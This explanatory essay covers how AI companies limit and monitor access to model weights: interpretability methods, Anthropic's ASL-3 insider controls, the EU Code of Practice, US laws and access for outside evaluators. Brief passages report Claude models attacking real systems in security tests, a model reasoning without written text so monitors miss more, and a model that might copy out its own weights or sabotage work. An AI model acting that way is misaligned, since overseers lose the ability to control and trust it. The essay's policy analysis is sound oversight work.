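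Interest in neurons revived in October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits before training a second model to untangle them. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

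In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of another Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. The experiment requires a way to set activations to zero, but no access to the weights. They also traced how earlier neurons drive a given neuron and how later ones use its output, which requires gradients or the weights connecting the neurons.

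**Attention circuits.** An attention head sets how much information one token receives from another. It multiplies the first token's vector by one weight matrix to get a query, multiplies the second token's vector by another to get a key, and takes the dot product of the two to get a score. Suppose each vector is a single number, the query weight is 2 and the key weight is 3. For tokens with values 1 and 0.5, the score is (2 × 1) × (3 × 0.5) = 3.

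A researcher who saves these scores learns what the head attended to in the texts she tried. To learn what it would attend to in any text, she needs the product of the two weights, here 6. In a real model, a program inside the zone could multiply the two matrices, score every pair of common words and return the hundred highest-scoring pairs without showing her either matrix.

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weight matrices into simpler parts, with the aim that only a few matter for any one input. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, CTO of the interpretability company Goodfire, expects researchers to use it for attention and other tools for the rest of the model. The parts add up to the original weights, so anyone who copied all of them would have the model. Researchers would have to leave the parts inside the research environment and take out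 only descriptions of what each one does.

**Quantization and pruning.** Quantization stores weights with fewer digits, which makes a model smaller and faster to run. After one training step, the taxi model's weights were 1.94 and 2.96. Rounding them to 2 and 3 changes the fare for one kilometre from about 5.74 to 6. Researchers look for ways of rounding that damage the model least. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that the model hardly uses.

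Both methods need a program that reads all the weights and writes a changed copy. The copy can stay inside the zone, where the company would test it and send the researcher the scores. In his Redwood Research post, Shlegeris was unsure whether this research could be done without frontier weights, since it might be important to do it on the final models a company plans to release. The damage from rounding depends on the values of the weights, which keep changing during training. This is a reason to run the program on the final model, but not to let the researcher take the model out of the zone.

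**Direct weight editing.** *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that improves a model by reading its weights and changing selected ones, without gradients or ordinary training. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, edited open Qwen models with 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters. In each attempt, it could run up to 300 Python analyses and send up to 50 requests to the edited model. Each request returned either the model's answers or its activations and log-probabilities.

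In the most successful attempt at mathematics, the agent changed 1,023 numbers in one column of one weight matrix, about one in every 800,000 weights in the smaller model. The model's accuracy on new questions rose from 8.35% to 37.8%. In two other attempts at the same task, the agent changed between one and two million numbers, and accuracy rose by 5 and 27.3 percentage points. In six of the 16 attempts, the agent decided it had found no reliable improvement and kept the original weights.

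The larger model gained much less, with its three accepted edits raising scores by 1.5 to 3 points. It already scored 97.7% on the mathematics test, and an edit that had looked excellent on the practice questions lowered that score slightly. In an earlier study, the same technique had mainly repaired a fault in the small model, which got stuck in loops and never finished its answers. Weight editing may therefore be more a way to repair weak models than a general replacement for training.

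The edit itself would be easy to permit, because the researcher would send a layer, a column and 1,023 numbers for the server to apply. Reading the weights is harder to permit, because the agent chose each analysis based on what it had just found. If approving and signing a new program takes two days, as in the invented example of the tiered environment, 300 consecutive analyses would take 600 days. This work needs a place where the agent can run its own code next to the weights and only a small amount of output can leave.

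### Questions that weights do not answer

Even full access to the weights leaves many scientific questions open. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that closed models are unsuitable for mechanistic interpretability and that open-weight models are sufficient only sometimes. A researcher who wants to know why a model learned something may also need its training data, training code, gradients or earlier checkpoints. Comparing several training runs that differ only in their random starting weights makes the conclusions stronger.

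Bucknall and Trager cite a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had not had that training. A brief statement from the developer would have revealed the error, which reading the weights might not have done.

Michaelov and colleagues use "closed models" to mean products that return only text, often through hidden instructions and filters, and that may change without notice. They cite a test in which accuracy at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. A company's internal interface can avoid these faults by letting researchers name an exact checkpoint, switch off the filters and request activations. It can also keep old checkpoints available so that colleagues can repeat an experiment.

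For questions about training, access to the data and intermediate checkpoints may matter more than access to the final weights. A company can grant each kind of access separately. Someone studying how a model developed a habit could probe twenty checkpoints through the interface and search the training data for examples of the habit, without being able to read any checkpoint's weights.

### Is interpretability an exception?

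Shlegeris treated interpretability as the main exception to his case for narrow interfaces. A commenter on his post thought that saving and adding residual-stream vectors would cover most interpretability research. RAND expected some of this research to need an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues placed mechanistic interpretability inside the Weight Enclave, among the systems that need direct access to weights.

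These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they partly answer different questions. Thiergart and colleagues put ordinary sampling and fine-tuning in the same category as interpretability, but nobody concludes that everyone who samples from a model must be able to read its weights. Their rule determines where the software runs, while the others are mainly concerned with how freely researchers can choose or write it.

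The draft standard is right about where to run this research. Every method described here requires running the model, and most also require gradients, a second copy of the model or calculations on the weights. All of that work belongs inside the zone. On who writes the software, the estimate about residual streams was reasonable in October 2025 but now looks too optimistic. Circuit graphs need gradients, and the neuron work of autumn 2026 needs access to individual neurons and columns of weights. A company could offer all of these as reviewed operations, but the list would be several times longer than the participant had in mind.

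The largest interpretability teams, however, are giving less priority to fully reverse-engineering models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that directly solve practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, from fully decomposing models to safety work that could help within 18 months.

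Much of this newer work involves reading activations. Lindsey explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more. Monitoring activations could catch some of what they miss. Such a monitor runs the same calculation on every request, so it is easy to review once and approve.

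### What a fixed menu costs

Approved operations work worst early in a project, when a researcher doesn't yet know what she is looking for. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and also seemed to respond to unrelated things. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the neuron was predicting that the next word would be "boat". The team's tool had missed this because it looked only at the words before each activation. A researcher who can change the tool can test that idea in an afternoon, but one who has to submit a new operation for approval may instead accept the wrong conclusion that the cases are unrelated.

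The operations an interface offers also influence which discoveries people make. An interface designed in 2025 around the residual stream would have seemed sufficient to many users. They could have done good work with probes, but they could not have noticed that a single neuron adds "John" in two unrelated settings.

This loss is hard to measure because people adapt to the access they have. Seven of the 12 researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all based mainly in universities, said access largely determined which projects they pursued. Some had dropped projects for lack of it. A company that counts only rejected requests for new operations would miss the projects nobody proposed.

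The remedy is to let a small group write its own code next to the weights, under an output limit or on an isolated network, and to turn whatever is useful into reviewed operations for everyone else. RAND's rules allow this, but the SL5 draft bans unsigned code and interactive coding in the enclave, so a company that follows the draft exactly would slow down exploratory interpretability more than almost any other research. An exception for perhaps twenty closely supervised people seems worth the risk, particularly since some of them will build the company's monitors.

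### Developing on an open model first

A company could reduce the need for such exceptions by having researchers develop each method on an open-weight model, where they can change code freely, and then run the finished program on the frontier model. Several methods have worked on models of very different sizes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their autoencoders on three Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and on popular open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, reproduced and extended earlier work on circuit graphs. Cammarata reports similar neurons in models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

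However, the settings often don't carry over. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire study. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept rose about twentyfold. A program that kept a fixed number or share of neurons would work on one model and fail on another.

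A frontier model may also have components that no open model has. The forum writer testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether the neuron methods apply to their unpublished architectures, though at least some of the work should transfer. Company researchers can check this on a small model built with the same components, though it will lack the frontier model's abilities.

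Test cases can also mislead. Researchers often test auditing tools on open models that they have deliberately trained to have a hidden behaviour, but Minder and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning makes such behaviours unrealistically easy to find. A tool that scores 91% on these models could miss hidden behaviours that a frontier model learned from broad training, and its users might conclude that there are none. Before trusting a negative result, a company should train a hidden behaviour into a copy of the frontier model, mixing the examples with plenty of ordinary training data, and check that the tool finds it.

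The researcher should expect to run her program several times, so she should submit it with built-in checks and adjustable settings, such as the layer or the number of neurons to keep. If the reviewers approve a range for each setting, she can change the settings within those ranges without another review.

Investigations of a particular model's misconduct are harder to prepare on an open model. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has put considerable effort into finding out why Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. Investigators can practise their tools on an open model, but they need prompt and fairly flexible access to the model that made those decisions, because each finding raises a new question about it. Since they mostly want to know what the model was considering when it acted, they should be able to answer many of their questions with activations and gradients.

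None of the methods in the table requires removing the weights from the zone. The last column shows how much of the work researchers could do beforehand on an open model.

| Method | Least access | What the researcher takes out | Work possible on an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, steering vectors | save and add activations | a few vectors, text | code; each model needs its own vectors |
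| Sparse autoencoders | a stream of activations to a computer inside the zone | active dictionary entries | training code |
| Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning | save and add activations on two checkpoints | average differences, text | most of it, but easy test cases mislead |
| Natural language autoencoders | copies of the model, trained inside the zone | descriptions in words | training code |
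| Attribution, circuit graphs | gradients computed on the server | scores and links | code; settings need adjusting |
| J-lens | gradients averaged on the server | lists of words | code; each model needs its own maps |
| Neuron analysis | set neurons; a reviewed program reads weight columns | promoted tokens, descriptions | code; thresholds change with size |
| Attention circuits | a reviewed program multiplies weight matrices | highest-scoring word pairs | code, if the attention design is similar |
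| Parameter decomposition | a training program reads the weights | descriptions of the parts | training code |
| Quantization, pruning | a program reads the weights and writes a changed copy | test scores | the method; the final model needs its own test |
| Direct weight editing | the agent's own code reads the weights; an operation writes the edit | test scores | general technique only; each model needs a new search |

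## What companies have disclosed and what rules require

Outsiders can only partly check how AI companies control access to their weights, because a full description of the defences would also help a thief. However, Anthropic has published dated plans and progress reports since 2024. According to these documents, the company guards its weights with approvals and limits on outgoing data, but in early 2026 it had not yet moved all its research to narrow interfaces.

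### Approvals and traffic limits at Anthropic

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the next step on its scale of protections. The plans, which remain in the public history of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026), included giving researchers "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". Anthropic also planned to end permanent high-level access to the weights and to plant fake weights that would expose intruders.

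ASL-3 took effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs the weights has to identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. Someone who hijacks a single account is therefore less likely to get the weights. The procedure is weaker against a dishonest researcher with a good reason for access, because the approver does not have to read the code she then runs.

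Anthropic also began to limit how much data can leave the computing environments that hold weights. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, calls these limits preliminary. The company's security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic expects the limits to fall over time until even an attacker who controlled many of its systems would struggle to remove the weights unnoticed. It said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

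Anthropic gave no figure for the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would hold up a thief for closer to weeks or decades. RAND's example limits for a 1-terabyte model range from 3.5 to 600 gigabytes a year. Stealing a well-compressed copy would take decades at the lowest limit and weeks at the highest.

Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protection for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the models' growing skill at hacking was the main reason for changes throughout the company's report, including the appendix on weight security.

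### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers, including criminal gangs, corporate spies and some of Anthropic's own staff. It covers basic insiders, who are employees without access to "systems that process model weights". It does not cover sophisticated insiders, who have permanent access or can request temporary access, even if they have never touched the weights. The standard is therefore not meant to stop a researcher who fine-tunes Claude with her own scripts, which is the case Shlegeris was worried about.

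The exclusion used to cover only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened it on 14 May 2025, about a week before announcing ASL-3, and described the revision as minor. Critics objected that the company had relaxed the requirement just before meeting it.

How many people this affects depends on what counts as a system that processes weights, which Anthropic did not explain. Taken literally, the phrase includes the server behind a sampling API, so every employee who can query an internal model would be a sophisticated insider. If it means only machines where people can run their own code, moving researchers to narrow interfaces would make most of them basic insiders, and ASL-3 would cover them without any change to its wording.

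The exclusion narrows what Anthropic promises, but its controls remain in place. Researchers still need a second person's approval, and the company said it would keep strengthening its defences against sophisticated insiders. The names "ASL-3" and RAND's "SL3" are misleadingly similar. RAND's level includes insiders who work with the weights, whereas a company can meet ASL-3 without solving the problem that narrow interfaces address.

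Another gap concerns the cloud companies whose computers Anthropic uses. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody would normally call an Amazon or Google employee an Anthropic insider, so Anthropic's promise to stop corporate spies should apply to those employees, even if they have access through their jobs to machines that process Claude's weights. The essay also considers the counterargument that these companies fall under a separate exclusion for highly sophisticated attackers.

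Whoever is right about the wording, the case shows that although narrow interfaces restrict the people who send requests to a machine, the people who operate it may be able to bypass them. The usual remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data from the machine's operator.

### A pilot not chosen and a prototype built

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its safety plans, includes a list of possible security projects from February 2026. One project, which the company did not choose, was a pilot in which all work with its models, "including internal research and training", would use APIs instead of raw weights. This proposal is the best public evidence of how Anthropic's researchers work. A company would be unlikely to pilot something it already did everywhere, so at least some researchers must still have been working with raw weights.

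In April, Anthropic selected two other projects. It may have pursued the API idea separately, but it has not reported doing so in its published goals. Anthropic also passed over a candidate study of using confidential computing throughout model development.

One of the chosen projects was a small imitation of a highly secure research environment, with isolated networks and a few limited remote connections that Anthropic calls "green lines". The aim was to find out how much such security would reduce productivity. Anthropic first planned to finish an inventory of components and a preliminary cost analysis by 15 May. On 5 May it moved the deadline to the end of September to free people for other security work, and said early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

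By October Anthropic was more optimistic. It had built prototype environments, mostly without the physical security, and run real types of work in them to measure the loss of productivity. It had also begun adding some of the controls it had identified to its production systems, and planned to run inference (using finished models to produce output) in isolated environments "in the near future". Starting with inference makes sense because it needs only a few standard operations, whereas research keeps requiring new ones. Anthropic has not published the productivity results, which would help other companies considering a similar design.

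For the other project, Anthropic built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all the tokens that its internal systems exchange, which has caught one harmless fault. The project is mainly a defence against secret changes to a model, but verifying outputs also makes it easier for a company to notice data hidden in them.

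In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027. It intends to use AI systems to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. This monitoring would partly offset the risk of direct access, because a researcher who ran a private copy of a model on company machines would leave a trace, but it would not help once she had taken the copy elsewhere.

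Neither Anthropic's ASL-3 report nor its roadmap gives the number of people who can reach the weights, permanently or on request, or the share of research that goes through narrow interfaces, so outsiders can't compare Anthropic's practice with RAND's caps on access. Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap for security reasons and gives all full-time employees the complete version. A rough count of people with access would probably help attackers less than a network diagram, and it would show whether the company was making progress.

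### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI described similar controls in a June 2024 post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. Access to sensitive resources such as weights could require approval from several people, and the research environment allowed outgoing traffic only to a fixed list of internet addresses.

These descriptions are more than two years old, and the July 2026 break-in showed how little readers can learn from a general description of controls. OpenAI's first search for copies of the affected models missed a checkpoint, which suggests the company had no complete and current list of where its weights were.

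Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in 2024, defined a series of security levels. The lower levels first limited access to raw weights, then prevented people outside the core research team from accessing them unilaterally. The top level relied on confidential computing. Later versions refer to RAND's security levels instead. Such a framework commits a company to a type of protection once its models become dangerous enough, but it does not include the number of researchers who currently work with raw weights.

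### The EU Code of Practice

The most specific public rules on interfaces to weights are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its security rules appear in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign the chapter agree to "harden interface-access to unreleased model parameters while in use". The chapter lists four objectives, each with a measure:

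| Objective | Measure |
|---|---|
| "prevention of unnecessary interface-access to model parameters" | "explicitly authorising only required software and persons", with multi-factor authentication and a check at least every six months |
| "reduction of the risk of vulnerability exploitation or data leakage" | "thorough review of any software interfaces" by a security team, or automated review to the company's highest standard, or both |
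| "reduction of the risk of model parameter exfiltration" | hardening the interfaces, "using methods such as output rate limiting" |
| "reduction of the risk of insider threats or compromised accounts" | "limiting the number of people who have non-hardened interface-access" |

This closely resembles RAND's approach of reviewed interfaces, capped output and wider access for only a few people, but it omits RAND's numbers. A company could let 500 people run their own code next to the weights and still argue that it had limited the number. It may also replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and introduce the measures in stages as its models become more capable.

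Other provisions would have helped OpenAI in July 2026. Companies must keep a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and receive alerts when anyone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. They should use confidential computing "as appropriate". They must also plan for insider threats, which the chapter says include a model that copies out its own weights or sabotages other work. Companies have to run background checks on anyone who has or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights. These checks cover the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic's standard leaves out, but they are a modest protection compared with a narrow interface.

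None of these security duties apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with weights that are "publicly available for download", presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

The exemption makes the scope of the rules depend on the progress of open models. The best open models trail closed ones by only months, so a company's flagship model could become exempt from the security rules within a year of release. The exemption also doesn't specify how to judge a model that is worse overall than an open one but better at, say, finding software flaws. A cautious company would require the open model to be at least as good in every dangerous area before relaxing protection of its own.

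The Commission's AI Office may know much more than the public does. Before releasing each model, signatories must send the office a report describing all their security measures. The report must explain how far these measures follow relevant standards or guidance, such as RAND's work on model weights, and justify any departure from the Code's list. National security law is the only ground for removing details from the AI Office's copy. The office could therefore ask each company how many people have non-hardened access and publish a combined figure without exposing any company's defences.

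### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by outsiders or its own staff. Each company can choose its own defences, as the law doesn't prescribe interfaces, output limits or a maximum number of people with access.

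The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, which include unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a theft with no known deaths or injuries might therefore not have to report it on that ground, although a warning would be most useful at that point.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline could matter after a theft of weights, but neither state requires companies to keep researchers away from raw weights.

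A third set of rules, minimum standards for companies' internal controls, did not yet exist as of early December 2026. The standards are due by 31 January 2027 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Access to weights would be an obvious subject for them to cover.

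### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators from outside a company raise the same problem as its own researchers: they can test a model more thoroughly with deeper access, but they also become people who might leak it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access to make agreements between companies and evaluators clearer:

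- **AL1, or black-box access:** evaluators send prompts and read the output, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. This might suit a minor update.
- **AL2, or grey-box access:** they also see some of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities. This might suit a large jump in capability.
- **AL3, or white-box access:** they can use activations and gradients and fine-tune the model. This might suit a model with radically new abilities, or a release that depends on the evaluators' findings.

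Each successive level also includes more information about the model, from basic documentation to comprehensive records. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often restrict evaluators to black-box access and give them days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The EU chapter goes further, suggesting that evaluation teams get adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits", and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It considers 20 business days an appropriate period for evaluation of most systemic risks. The same standard applies to independent evaluators, whom companies must normally appoint. The chapter does not list access to weights, and "as appropriate" gives companies wide discretion to refuse the access it does list. Charnock and colleagues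 propose their access levels partly because nobody had specified what "as appropriate" requires.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the security side of this question in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They drew on 39 experts and adopted the same three levels, but sorted some kinds of access differently. Their grey-box level already includes fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues count as white-box access, and their white-box level extends to reading and changing the weights.

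The difference matters because a company that agrees to "white-box access" could mean either a reviewed interface that computes gradients or a copy of the model. Evaluators can do nearly all the tests that need activations, gradients or fine-tuning without being able to read the weights, and Charnock and colleagues recommend interfaces that allow this. An agreement that listed the permitted operations would be clearer than either set of levels.

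Hurel and colleagues also warn that access which looks low-risk can lead to something worse if an attacker steals an evaluator's login details or uses an account that the company forgot to close. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports an example from Anthropic's data-labelling vendors, where a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which they could use for roughly two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The opening lasted several weeks, until Anthropic closed it on the day it confirmed an outside tip. The interface protected the weights, which nobody took, but it did not prevent misuse of the models, so companies need to limit and log what evaluators' accounts can do.

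In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone soon published them on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Evaluators can also learn a lot without access to a model's internals. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also used other evidence that Anthropic had not made public. This kind of information is more useful than access to activations for questions such as how many people can reach the weights.

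Anthropic and OpenAI have both let independent evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had been given employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

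The terms "employee-like" and "embedded" don't specify whether these evaluators can save activations, fine-tune models or read weights. At Anthropic, an ordinary employee needs a reason and a second person's approval to access the weights, so employee-like access would at most let METR's staff make the same request. At OpenAI, Goodfire is the most likely of the four to need a model's internals, since it could hardly use its interpretability methods on text alone, but most of those methods would work through a narrow interface.

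Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on what access such evaluators need, who should fund them and how to protect their independence. The proposal would be more useful if Anthropic distinguished between these kinds of access and stated which ones METR already has.
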